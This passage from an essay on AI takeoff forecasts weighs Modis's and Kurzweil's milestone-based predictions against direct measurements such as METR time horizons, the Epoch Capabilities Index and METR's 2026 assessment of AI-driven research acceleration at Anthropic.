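Modis's rating of AI has also gone up. In a preprint, he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet. In 2025 he called the two comparable, and in 2026 he expected AI to add more. A small change in a forecast date is enough to produce this rise, so it may not reflect a growing appreciation of AI. In his scoring, a shorter gap to the next milestone means more complexity, and the internet's gap was 28 years. With the AI milestone dated to 2023, a next milestone in 2052 gives AI a gap of 29 years and puts it below the internet, while one in 2050 gives it a gap of 27 years and puts it above.

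Another judge could reach a very different count. Someone who wanted Korotayev's formula to succeed could include CRISPR gene editing (2012), mRNA vaccines (2020), AI models that reason at length (2024) and AI agents (2026). Modis could reply that, of these, only AI compares with farming or the steam engine. But his own AI milestone also includes big data and social media, even though Facebook opened in 2004. Splitting it up would bring his count closer to the formula's. Modis calls the method approximate. The forecasts needed a panel to agree in 2000 on what would qualify as a milestone.

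The date of peak growth is just as hard to check against events. When Modis applied his method to thirteen evolutionary transitions listed by Richard Coren, the fastest growth came around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990, though he admitted it was partly luck. If a 130-year gap counts as agreement, evidence from the past 26 years can hardly count against either date.

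### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's forecasts are more specific, and he has graded many of them himself. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made 108 predictions for 2009. By his count, 89 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Three were partially correct, two were about ten years off and one was wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 94.4%.

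The science journalist John Rennie disputed this score in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had marked himself correct for predicting that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Rennie cites a forecast in a 2008 market survey that such chips would have only about 6% of the non-memory market even by 2015. Kurzweil also defended a prediction about glasses that project images into the eye by arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

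Rennie objects to some of the successes too. In 1990 Kurzweil foresaw people using portable computers to reach networks of libraries and databases, but in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers. Kurzweil's forecast was still right, but a forecaster could have made it by looking at France, without a law of accelerating returns.

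Neither man's grading is a fair test. Kurzweil graded his own predictions and hadn't yet released his item-by-item analysis, while Rennie picked examples that suited his case. Even so, Kurzweil's dates were too early in the failures Rennie found. He expected that by 2009 cars would drive themselves on intelligent highways and automatic translation of phone calls would be in common use. Both technologies now exist, but they arrived at least ten years later than he predicted. An error of that size would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to about 2040, but a few failures are a weak basis for such a correction, and most of the 108 predictions concerned devices rather than intelligence.

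The 2029 forecast has a test. Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass as human by then.

### Where 2029 stands among current forecasts

According to Rennie, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected in 2010 that Kurzweil's timeline was highly unrealistic. That timeline now falls within the range of ordinary opinion. In July 2026, pooled user forecasts on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

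Expert surveys give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date for human-level AI of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Both dates assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100. The institute counts AI as human-level only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could satisfy the terms of Kurzweil's bet long before it met that standard, so part of the twenty-year difference comes from the definitions. The institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

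If Kurzweil is right that human-level AI will arrive in 2029, it will be partly for reasons he didn't give. He expected researchers to build it by reverse-engineering the brain. The companies now closest to it train large networks on text and then on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cheap computing, which he did forecast, was important to this approach, but it isn't a reason to expect human-level AI in 2029 specifically.

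### What direct measurement shows

Forecasters in 2005 had to infer progress towards AI from hardware prices, but they can now measure what AI systems do. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then tests how often an AI system succeeds at tasks of different lengths. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the experts take, at which it would succeed in half of its attempts.

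According to METR (2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, or eight doublings in three years. Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates were about four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year.

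These numbers are approximate. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Shorter measurements also depend on which tasks are used. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth.

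A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean a system can do any two-day job. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

METR's staff tried to correct for some of this in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's researchers also asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical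 arguments. Developers can train a model on a million programming problems because a computer marks the answers, but they have no automatic way to judge whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, makes a stronger criticism, based on what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Naam finds that their systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those trends predict. These records may understate what the systems can do, because staff who expect failure on a long job will break it into pieces first. Still, the work Naam's figures cover is closer than METR's tasks to the work that would have to speed up in a takeoff.

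Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's average of 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch estimates that progress sped up by about 90% in 2024, but it has been fairly steady since. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole industry during the past year, the score should have risen by nearly 30 points.

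### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The current rate of AI improvement bears on when takeoff happens. The speed of takeoff depends on whether those improvements make further improvement faster, and the evidence on that changed between September and November 2026.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research weren't yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seemed to be getting stronger. Anthropic reported the same month that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. It also reported that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work Claude had led.

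METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed study so far by outsiders. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looked at unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

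The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores have climbed an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

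METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI hadn't doubled its pace, although the headlines make the two seem contradictory. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how close Anthropic already was to that doubling in August. The company's public report put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

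Employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. If half of the work goes twelve times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the total time falls to 1/24 + 1/2, or 54% of what it was, a speed-up of 1.85 times. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't more than double the overall speed unless it also did some of the other half.

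That other half seems to include the most important research decisions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

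Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. That reason is sensible if the feedback is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison.

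Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

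Zvi is right that several well-informed people expected too little. But an explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, while a single lasting doubling only produces a steeper line. One year of data, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, can't distinguish the two. The data are good evidence that AI contributes to its own development, which was only a conjecture when I. J. Good described it, but much weaker evidence about where the process leads.

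### What a billion-year trend adds

The milestone curves have gained at most a handful of new points since 2000, and the researchers who plot them disagree about which events should count. METR's series doubled eight times in three years. A forecaster estimating a date from both should therefore give nearly all the weight to METR's series.

Neither direct measurements nor the long trend show which ability would be enough for takeoff. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working month of 167 hours around May 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours around July 2028. Nobody knows whether either horizon would let AI take over AI research.

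The historical trend is now useful only as a reason to take large changes seriously. Someone who thinks growth has always been steady should find METR's figures harder to believe than someone who knows that growth sped up with farming and again with industry. This contribution is real but small, and a forecaster can get it without a formula, just by knowing that growth has sped up before.

### Observations that would separate the views

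The rapid progress in 2026 is consistent with all four forecasts, which differ about what comes next. Kurzweil expected it, and it fits Good's mechanism and Hanson's new growth mode. It even fits Modis's view, since he puts the present near the steepest part of his S-curve.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement feeds on itself | Doubling times keep shrinking as AI does more of the research | AI does most of the research, and the pace stays level |
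| Kurzweil's steady trend in computing | The price of computation falls at the usual rate even after AI designs the chips | A sharp break in that rate |
| Hanson's growth modes | World output doubles every month or so, after a change lasting a few years | AI replaces most workers, and output grows at ordinary rates |
| Modis's and Jin's S-curves | Advances thin out, by the late 2030s at the latest | Several undisputed breakthroughs before 2040 |

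METR's time horizons could help to test the first of these views, but not quickly. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows about tenfold in one year and about 400-fold in two, and becomes infinite after 40 months. The difference after one year would be hard to detect, because a new set of tasks could raise GPT-5's score by more than half. The difference after two years would be obvious if METR still had tasks long enough to measure it.

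An S-curve is harder to recognise in advance. METR rejects a logistic fit for its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends examining what produces the curve instead of fitting it. For AI, this means tracking how many chips and how much AI labour research needs for the same gain. If those amounts kept rising, that would be an early sign of a ceiling, even while benchmark scores were still climbing.

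The inputs also matter because people can slow progress on purpose. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If progress slows in 2027 because companies train fewer models, the graph could look like the top of an S-curve. A slowdown would be evidence for Modis only if the companies were still trying to go faster, with at least as many chips and researchers as before.
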